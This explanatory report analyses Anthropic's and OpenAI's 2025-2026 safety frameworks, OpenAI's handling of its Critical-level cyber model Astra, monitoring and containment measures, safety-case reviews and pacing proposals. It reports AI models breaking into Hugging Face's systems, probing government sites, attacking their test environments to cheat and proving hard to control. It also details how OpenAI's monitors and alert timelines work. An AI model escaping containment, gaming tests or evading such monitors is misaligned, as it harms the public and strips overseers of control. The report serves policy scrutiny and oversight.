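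The AI research threshold was harder to settle. Readers of version 3.0 could not tell whether doubling the rate of progress meant doubling researchers' output or doubling the improvement in AI itself. Anthropic meant the second, which is much harder to reach.

Under version 3.4, Anthropic's models cross the threshold if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also cross it if AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to even faster progress. Anthropic added that the second test is not met if overall progress stays level, even if it would have been far slower without AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chip shortage would have cut yearly progress from ninefold to threefold, but research done by the models restores it to ninefold. Without the models, ninefold progress would have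 taken two years instead of one, so they have doubled the rate of progress, but they do not meet the second test.

Anthropic's reason is that this threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend may simply continue. That reasoning suits this purpose, but the danger of models sabotaging research depends on how much of the research they do, even if overall progress is steady. Anthropic covers that danger under a separate sabotage threshold, for which its own plan requires only that it report on the risk.

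Anthropic conceded that the AI research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The threshold matters less than the old AI R&D-5 did, because crossing it no longer commits the company to stop unless one of the two situations in the appendix applies. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) says that the Financial Times reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had activated part of the policy.

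## OpenAI's rule to halt at its Critical level, and the model that reached it

When Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge in February 2026, OpenAI still had a similar pledge, made in April 2025. OpenAI had promised to halt development of any model at Critical, its highest risk level, until it had specified adequate safeguards. Less than six months after Anthropic's change, OpenAI had a model that it thought might be Critical, and its published policy still listed no safeguards for Critical models.

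### What OpenAI promised in April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of a policy the company issued in December 2023. OpenAI dropped the old low and medium ratings, which had played no part in its work, and kept two levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model creates an unprecedented kind of threat.

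| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in making known weapons | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without people |
| Cyberattacks | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful security flaws by itself | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
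| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Outperforms human research scientists, or delivers a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI can develop a High model under suitable security, and can release it once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. The framework's appendix gives examples of safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones. In all three areas, OpenAI promised instead to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

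OpenAI did not expect to need this rule. It had no Critical models in April 2025, and it expected to update the framework again "before reaching such a level with any model". If it had made that update in time, it would have had a standard ready and might not have needed to stop.

The wording also gives OpenAI a lot of discretion. The halt ends when the company has *specified* safeguards that it decides would meet a standard it also writes. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

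*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) advertised stronger requirements for what counts as sufficiently minimizing a risk. Under a new procedure, staff must list the ways a harm could happen, match each to a safeguard, and set a target for how well that safeguard has to work, but OpenAI set no minimum for the target. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the same year, praised the new attention to misaligned models inside the company but objected that OpenAI never said how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

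The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its required safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must then judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Separately, the advisory group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, but OpenAI did not promise to announce when this consideration was decisive.

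### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first serious dispute over whether OpenAI had followed this framework concerned the High level. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as reaching that level for cyberattacks. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, said OpenAI had released it without safeguards the framework required.

The missing safeguards were those against misbehavior by the model itself. For a model rated High for cyberattacks, the framework requires protection against misuse before outsiders get access, and protection against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". The misalignment requirement concerns heavy use by OpenAI's own staff more than the public release. Of the three areas, only cyberattacks has the misalignment requirement at the High level.

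OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, meaning that the model could carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy.

The framework mentions the combination only in the column that describes the risk. OpenAI explains there that a model able to get around its technical safeguards could undermine the company's control of every other risk if the model also had long-range autonomy. The column that lists the required safeguards does not include this condition.

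The Midas Project's reading fits the text better, because the framework states no exception where it sets out what OpenAI must do. OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the rule, since a model that cannot work for long by itself is less likely to escape control. But the framework already allows for that argument. It lists five claims that OpenAI can use to show that its protection against misalignment is adequate, and one of them is that the model cannot act autonomously, with tests of long-range autonomy as the evidence. OpenAI could have accepted that the requirement applied and tried to meet it with that claim. Instead, it argued that the requirement did not apply, and so settled an ambiguity in its own favour when it already had a model that the answer would affect.

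### How California's law affects a published promise

The dispute had legal significance because California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) can turn a company's voluntary promise into a legal duty. The governor signed the act on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to TensorFeed. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. If a developer breaks its own framework, California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

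*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the act, explains that companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies have the power to check their claims. California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be. The level of detail affects enforcement, because a prosecutor could establish whether a company had run a monitor it promised to run, but would struggle to prove that it had failed to "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

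The penalty is also small compared with the cost of waiting. In the invented example earlier, a month's delay cost a developer $500 million. At that rate, $1 million covers less than an hour and a half of delay. A public lawsuit might hurt the company far more through lost trust, but the fine alone would not be reason enough to stop work for a month.

A law that enforces whatever a company writes also gives the company a reason to write less. Habryka gave the same warning in 2023 about any policy that people treat as binding. SB 53 lets developers change their frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They can also split their promises between documents. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it complied with SB 53 and the European code of practice. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation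 of its approach, and said that this included internal practices beyond what the law required.

TensorFeed describes the newer document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, as the legally enforceable part. Its assessments apply to released models and, for the risk of a model evading oversight, to some models that OpenAI uses internally. The promise to halt at the Critical level applies to models still in development, so it is unclear whether California could enforce it.

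### August 2026: Astra

On the evening of 6 August 2026, after several days of tests and expert advice, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, an unreleased model. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company tightened its security controls, including by limiting Astra's access to networks and tools and better protecting its weights. It paused activities involving Astra that did not yet meet the new controls. It also began to monitor Astra's written reasoning whenever the model worked as an agent, including during training.

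Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and described this as what its framework required. The framework's 2025 wording was stricter and required OpenAI to "halt" development.

OpenAI had already had a containment failure in July, when other models it was testing, not including Astra, broke into Hugging Face's systems. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring had not been running on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

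OpenAI described its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model tries tasks and gets rewards for success. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller ones. It had also moved research jobs into more isolated environments, designed so that a model that broke through one barrier would not automatically reach the internet.

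The new monitoring starts with small classifiers that read the model's internal activity at every token, the short piece of text that a model produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which check the model's actions and any visible reasoning for signs of unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff should then pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. A model could therefore keep going for about an hour after the first sign of trouble, which is a long time for a system that can attack computers faster than a person can.

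OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing as running the monitored models. Constantin's description of this as "a fifth of the machine" is an overstatement, because the 20 percent applies only to monitored work, not all of the company's computing. If monitored work used 40 percent of the company's computing, to take an invented figure, the monitors would add 8 percent to the total. Even so, monitoring is a substantial and continuing use of computing.

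OpenAI also announced that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework to go beyond its current approach and bring together safeguards across training and release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was already under way.

### September 2026: OpenAI declares Astra Critical and safe to release

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, making it the first model the company had placed at that level. Astra had scored 100 percent on a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and found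 two previously unknown flaws. In sessions led by experts, it also found new ways to break out of a well-protected browser and to take full control of a well-protected operating system.

In the same post, OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. It had to address both people who wanted to use the model for attacks and the possibility that the model would attack something on its own.

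OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the attempts in a test set to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI still needed other filters to catch the remaining 8.5 percent. It also applied stricter rules to accounts it considered risky and at first gave only a small group of testers access for advanced security work.

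These limits restricted the ability that made Astra dangerous, which was also one that OpenAI particularly wanted to sell. Fortune (2026) reported that the company saw defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI also acknowledged that the restrictions would block some legitimate work by organisations trying to protect themselves.

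The evidence about Astra's own behaviour came mainly from tests. OpenAI gave models extremely hard security tasks with a tempting opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. In another test, an automated reviewer refused to allow an action, and Astra never tried to get around the refusal. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

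This is a large improvement on a problem that had just caused damage, and it is useful evidence, though much weaker than the demonstration from a model's internal workings that Anthropic had suggested in 2023. OpenAI's post did not give the number of attempts behind Astra's zero, so readers cannot tell how low the true rate is likely to be. A model could also have avoided the trap because it recognised it. Besides running the tests, OpenAI extended to Astra's users the kind of monitoring it had developed for its own staff, which could stop suspicious activity automatically. It later released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

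### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

OpenAI stopped some work and continued other work.

| Work | What OpenAI did | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, including some training of Astra | Paused it after the Hugging Face incident | After two weeks |
| Astra activities that did not meet the new security controls | Paused them on 7 August | Gradually; a significant number were still paused on 18 August |
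| Astra training and tests that met the controls | Continued them | Does not apply |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Put it on hold | 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental runs | Held them back | Still on hold on 1 September |

An accident that had already happened, rather than the rule about Critical models, seems to have prompted the two-week pause, which makes the pause weaker evidence for the framework. OpenAI attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident, and *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates it to July, before the company had any finding about Astra's level. The finding of 7 August led directly to narrower measures, namely the pause on non-compliant Astra work and the extra monitoring.

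The hold on the largest run came closer to the halt in development that OpenAI had promised, but it applied to only one future run, and OpenAI continued some development of Astra throughout. The company did not say when the hold began. If it began with the finding on 7 August, it lasted three weeks.

OpenAI could argue that it promised to halt development of a model that *had reached* the Critical level, and that on 7 August it only suspected this. By the time it was sure, it considered the safeguards sufficient, so on this reading the duty to halt never applied. The wording allows this defence, but the rule would then let a developer continue work for weeks while it was uncertain, finish the safeguards in the meantime, and confirm that the model was Critical only when it no longer had to stop.

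Another passage of the framework makes that reading harder to defend. It says that models "forecasted to reach" the Critical level also require extreme caution and additional safeguards during development. OpenAI did add safeguards on 7 August. But Anthropic had followed a stricter rule in May 2025, when it could not rule out that its model had crossed a weapons threshold and so treated the model as though it had. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to stop all development of Astra until it had a Critical standard.

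OpenAI wrote whatever standard it used for Astra after the model had arrived. When it first suspected that Astra was Critical, its framework contained no Critical safeguards. By 18 August the company had defined stronger security requirements and was starting to put them into effect. It restarted the largest run ten days later, and on 1 September it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient "under our Preparedness Framework", although the published framework had not changed. OpenAI may have written a fuller standard for internal use, since the 2025 rule did not oblige it to publish one. It did publish a description of Astra's safeguards, but that description does not specify what the next Critical model needs. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, and did not do so.

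OpenAI moved from suspicion to approval in 25 days largely because engineers knew how to build the missing safeguards. They could isolate networks, move research jobs, train classifiers and measure how often the model refused. To address the question about the model's own goals, OpenAI accepted behavioural tests backed by monitoring. If it had required a method that nobody had yet invented, it could not have set a release date.

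Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote on 7 August that he was "proud that we are erring on the side of caution". In *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*, Constantin (2026) thought this might be the first time a leading developer had slowed down because of what its own model could do, but questioned whether OpenAI had acted in time, given how often its containment had already failed. Both points are fair. OpenAI published an inconvenient finding within a day and accepted real delays to its research, but it also reached the Critical level without the safeguards that its policy said should be ready, and then interpreted "halt" loosely enough to continue.

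A dispute about staffing made it harder for outsiders to trust that interpretation. On 17 August, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, saying its research leaders for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. In both accounts, senior staff in separate areas now held these responsibilities, and the disagreement is over whether they still amounted to a team.

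The arrangement did not change who made the formal decision, because the framework gives that power to OpenAI's leadership on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. But it could still affect the quality of that advice. Constantin was concerned that no single team would see all the risks together. This would matter for a model like Astra, which could do harm both by helping attackers and by acting on its own.

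### Safety cases for training

OpenAI's framework had mostly relied on decisions about a model's level. Its safety-case guidelines of 28 September instead call for documentation on each frontier training run. OpenAI acknowledged that it would be hard to make full safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complications.

卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, explains the procedure in detail. The documentation has to cover three things:

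- how training discourages misaligned behaviour, for example by repairing tasks that reward cheating and by checking whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test
- how the company contains the model
- how monitors would catch known kinds of misbehaviour

Another employee then looks for flaws in the argument, assesses the risk independently, and writes a dissent report. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist, the head of safety, and a head or vice-president of research, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody answers an urgent alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI also wants a plan ready for pausing every affected run at once if someone discovers a problem that undermines the safety case, such as a new security flaw.

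After a serious incident, researchers would try to work out how training had produced the behaviour, for instance by removing parts of the process and comparing the results. OpenAI would publish its conclusions and tell affected outsiders as soon as possible. The leader responsible for a run would answer in performance reviews for the safety case and any incident. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them, and expected to revise them.

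The veto is a significant change because, under the 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group can only recommend, and OpenAI's leadership can decide without it. Giving each reviewer a veto lets one worried executive stop a run without persuading the others. The dissent report is useful too, since it puts objections in writing before the company spends money on the run. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and the guidelines don't specify how much evidence is enough.

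Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how AI may develop, considers that last problem fatal for now. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Reviewers would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under heavy pressure to let work continue, and a company might carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval".

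Westover was criticising a system in which outside auditors review a model before its release. One objection was that checking only releases would miss dangers that arise earlier, such as the theft of a model or of the ideas behind it. This applies less to OpenAI's guidelines, because OpenAI's reviews begin during training. The objection about evidence applies at least as strongly, because OpenAI's own executives would make the judgement. Still, the guidelines could stop a run over ordinary failures like those OpenAI had just experienced, such as a broken sandbox or an unanswered alert, even while the larger question about the model's goals is unresolved.

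By November OpenAI had improved its ability to stop its work. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's safeguards during research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), OpenAI trains its models in environments without an internet connection and stops the work automatically if its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also stop the output of a research job within 35 seconds of an order. In August, OpenAI had described a process in which staff could take half an hour to decide.

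In September OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify its new practices. It does not appear to have published this rewrite of its Preparedness Framework by early December 2026, though it had by then proposed shared safety checks for the whole industry. The April 2025 promise therefore remains its published rule for models that reach the Critical level in biology or self-improvement. OpenAI has still not published the safeguards that would let it continue developing a model that could fully automate AI research.

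## Autumn 2026: delays chosen case by case, and proposals for shared conditions

By September 2026, leading figures at both Anthropic and OpenAI were publicly arguing for slower AI development. Anthropic delayed particular pieces of work when it saw reason to, but did not restore the pause pledge it had withdrawn in February. Both companies proposed conditions that every leading developer would share.

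### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, which is known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which he wanted every company to react to as though its own models had carried it out. The attack hurt nobody and did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, just as misaligned, could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers.

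He wanted companies to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. He also wanted companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments to seek similar agreements with authoritarian states. He stressed that pacing did not mean halting training.

Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent, so researchers could learn little from them about dangerous AI. Researchers can learn more from current models, and he believed that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. If-then commitments follow the same reasoning, since they require developers to stop only once models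 are dangerous. But seven months before he made this argument, Anthropic had dropped its own promise to stop.

In an essay titled *An alien mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, called that same September for shared triggers. These would ease the fear of losing ground to rivals, which had weakened every pause pledge, because the rivals would have to stop too. But someone has to choose the triggers, and two months later Leicht (2026) wrote in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that still no one knew what pacing meant or how to implement it.

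### Three decisions at Anthropic

Amodei disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, that Anthropic had held back three pieces of work. One was the pretraining of its next model. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of it.

| Work held back | What Anthropic wanted to improve | When the delay ends |
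|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model | Alignment, and security for the weights | After at least six weeks, in January 2027 |
| General release of new frontier models | Filters against misuse | When Anthropic considers the filters good enough |
| Full use of one frontier model inside the company | Monitoring and controls, with further testing | No date given |

Some news reports treated these as the same. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described the six weeks as a delay to a model's public release. The passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* applies them to pretraining, which happens well before a release.

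Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security" before training its next generation of models, but he did not explain in the announcement how anyone would measure it. He also wrote that the filters did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require, and he gave no figure for that standard either. Anthropic can at least test filters by attacking them, but it has no comparable test for alignment. The delay that depends on the filters therefore lasts until they improve, while the one that depends partly on alignment has a set end date.

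Anthropic alone decides whether to extend the delay. Amodei said it might do so if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now have evaluators working inside Anthropic. Under the September plan, these evaluators verify and report but do not decide when work resumes.

Anthropic's published policy did not obviously call for the pretraining delay. It requires a delay only if Anthropic is clearly ahead with a model past the AI research threshold, or if every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. Amodei cited neither condition. He said the company had acted proactively and not in response to a safety incident.

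The limit on internal use addresses a danger that delaying release does not, since a model can misbehave while only the company's own staff are using it. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many people at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models, which had proved hard to control in tests, could be released safely. Some expected to solve the problem, and others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. Anthropic responded that keeping a model in-house does not by itself make it safe. Staff opinion does not establish how dangerous the models are, but it shows that people with the best access to them disagreed about a judgement their employers were making alone.

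### How the delay compares with a pause pledge

Under its 2023 pledge, Anthropic would have had to stop until the missing safeguard was ready. But the company chose to start the pretraining delay and can end it whenever it likes, so it could begin the run in January with alignment methods no better than November's without breaking a promise.

On the other hand, Anthropic carried out this delay, whereas it is not known to have paused under the pledge, which was in force for nearly two and a half years. Having discretion may have helped. Under the pledge, staff had to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, and Karnofsky described the pressure on them to find that it had not. In November the company could hold a model back without first proving that it was dangerous.

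The delay was also short enough to afford. At the invented rate of $500 million a month, six weeks would cost about $700 million, much less than the $4 billion that the developer in the earlier example stood to lose by going ahead at once. Even a developer that counted only its own costs would have accepted the delay. Anthropic had just raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), and its shares rose about 7 percent after the announcement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The rise gives no sign that investors saw a serious loss, though one morning's trading in a stock less than two weeks old is weak evidence. None of this shows whether Anthropic would wait five years for a research result.

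Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated that it would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thought his group's model slightly underestimated the effect (Lifland, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). Both could be right, because a delay can set a company back against its competitors without putting off dangerous capabilities by much. Anthropic's next model may reach customers six weeks late, but its researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime and use the improvements when the training run begins.

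The delay may still be useful for security. Anthropic can fix particular weaknesses in six weeks, and it is better to fix them before the new weights exist than after. But six weeks is a small part of the year or two that Amodei thought alignment research could use well.

Supporters also pointed to Anthropic's staffing changes. Nolan reports that the company had indefinitely moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. Williams and Freund had asked in February for commitments on staffing. These moves are decisions rather than commitments, but they will probably affect the research for longer than the six weeks will.

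RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. He argued that if its leaders think AI has about an 80 percent chance of going well when they build it quickly, but only 60 percent when a rival does, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. The arithmetic is correct, but any developer that trusts itself more than its rivals can produce similar numbers, which was Campos's objection to escape clauses in 2023. The comparison also leaves out how Anthropic's presence affects other developers' speed. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic's example leads others both to race and to adopt its safety practices, which he considers badly inadequate.

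Another commenter asked how anyone could tell whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and been about to spend its computing power on later stages of training anyway. A third replied that faking a delay after such a public statement would be very risky because someone inside would expose it. The risk of exposure offers some protection, but not much if few employees know what the schedule would otherwise have been. The embedded evaluators could settle the question by checking whether Anthropic had planned to start the run in November.

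### The law Amodei prefers

Amodei still considers stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He believes that people can build AI safely, and wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This reverses the burden of proof in Anthropic's 2023 pledge, which was to stop unless it had adequate safeguards. Anthropic now says it would stop if it became convinced that safe AI was impossible, which hardly any single test result could establish.

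Amodei wants the law to require some of what the company no longer promises to do. One option in his essay is to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. The other is to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Johnson reports that Amodei is open to both but more enthusiastic about the second, because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. A federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when a pause was warranted.

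This is close to the law Hubinger hoped for in 2023. A developer could no longer rewrite the rule or be the only judge of its own compliance. But the proposed wording does not specify the thresholds, what counts as a "corresponding" improvement, or what evidence would prove one. An agency that tried to specify these for a model able to automate AI research would face the question Anthropic failed to answer when it tried to define ASL-4.

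The incentive Amodei describes works better for filters and network security than for evidence about a model's goals, as it did under the companies' own policies. Lifland nevertheless supports giving the government power to block models. He expects contested judgements, given the state of the science, but prefers them to letting companies weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

Westover's objection to safety cases for dangerous models also applies to waiting for a threshold, and he has further arguments against waiting. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. A company might identify the threshold correctly and still take longer to stop than it expected. He also thinks other countries will doubt a promise to stop later, whereas a company that accepts the disadvantages of slowing down now shows that it is serious. Finally, he argues that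 if bad behaviour in a test can halt a company's work, the company has a reason to run fewer tests that might reveal such behaviour.

His colleagues Larsen and Dean favour the option that Amodei likes less. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that independent auditors check the figures. In its example, a company spends 64 percent of its computing power on making models more capable. A cap would reduce that to 19 percent and free the difference for customers, safety research and filters. Auditors can measure computing power today, so a cap could take effect without anyone first proving that a model is dangerous or safe. To decide when to lift the cap, though, regulators would need much of the same missing evidence.

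Amodei also proposed a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, under which companies would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Nolan reports that on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters had called for a ban on recursive self-improvement.

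The AI Futures Project has estimated the effect of each measure:

| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 15 percent cap on computing for capabilities research, from January 2027 | The "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself | About a year |

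These are rough outputs of the group's own models, and the group wants a much larger slowdown than Amodei does. The ranking is more believable than the figures, since a rule that affects all research should delay progress more than one that affects a single run. Lifland thinks even a year or two would be too short to learn with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. He expects this to take many years and therefore to require an agreement with China. If he is right, Amodei's law would have to block models for far longer than Amodei seems to expect, or let them through on weak evidence.

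In October, Anthropic set a goal in its Frontier Safety Roadmap to provide some of the missing detail in a policy framework on the pace of AI development. The target date is 15 January 2027, about when the pretraining delay may end. Like the other Roadmap goals, this is not a hard commitment.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's sequel. The proposal, by Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the company itself, asks developers to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. At each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before going further.

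The limit is relative to people because alignment might not be enough. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that, according to Altman and Brockman, people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. On this view, the interpretability result that Anthropic described in 2023 would not by itself justify building a model of unlimited ability. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable.

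OpenAI wants the first check to concern monitorability, meaning how well people can monitor a model. But its proposal specifies neither the threshold nor how a developer would pass the check, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*. Anthropic left the same two gaps at ASL-4 in 2023, though it sketched what might fill them. Downes (2026), in a commentary on *People must remain in control of the future*, concluded that the proposal amounts to having no limits. That fairly describes its present effect, since no developer can exceed a limit without a value. However, OpenAI presents the proposal as a starting point, and a week earlier its chief scientist had suggested how to measure a limit.

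In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. For a text of *N* tokens,

log-perplexity = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) ÷ *N*, with *n* = *N*,

where each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower score is better. With natural logarithms, the usual convention, a score of 0.7 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 50 percent.

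Pachocki expected transformative new abilities to appear at scores of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, though he did not know which ones. He suggested that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

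Developers might have little time to reach it. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated from OpenAI's figures that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.70 to 0.68 would take 11 months at the old rate and about seven weeks at the new one. The acceleration might be partly an artefact, since OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text.

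Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, as Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 140. Their losses per token would be 1.0 and 0.71, so the second would seem much closer to the limit. Developers could correct this by dividing by the number of characters instead, and OpenAI employees replied that such adjustments would be easy.

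A more serious limitation of perplexity is that it doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and the later model could do far more. A limit based only on perplexity would have missed most of that progress. Pachocki also refers to "other measurements", which could include ones that capture this progress, but does not specify them.

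Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included the company's own pretraining curve. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said he was eager to work on shared measures. He called pretraining loss an excellent research tool, but thought a complete system of limits would have to make up for the measure's drawbacks. The two companies were now publishing figures that developers usually keep secret, which neither had done to support its own policy in 2023.

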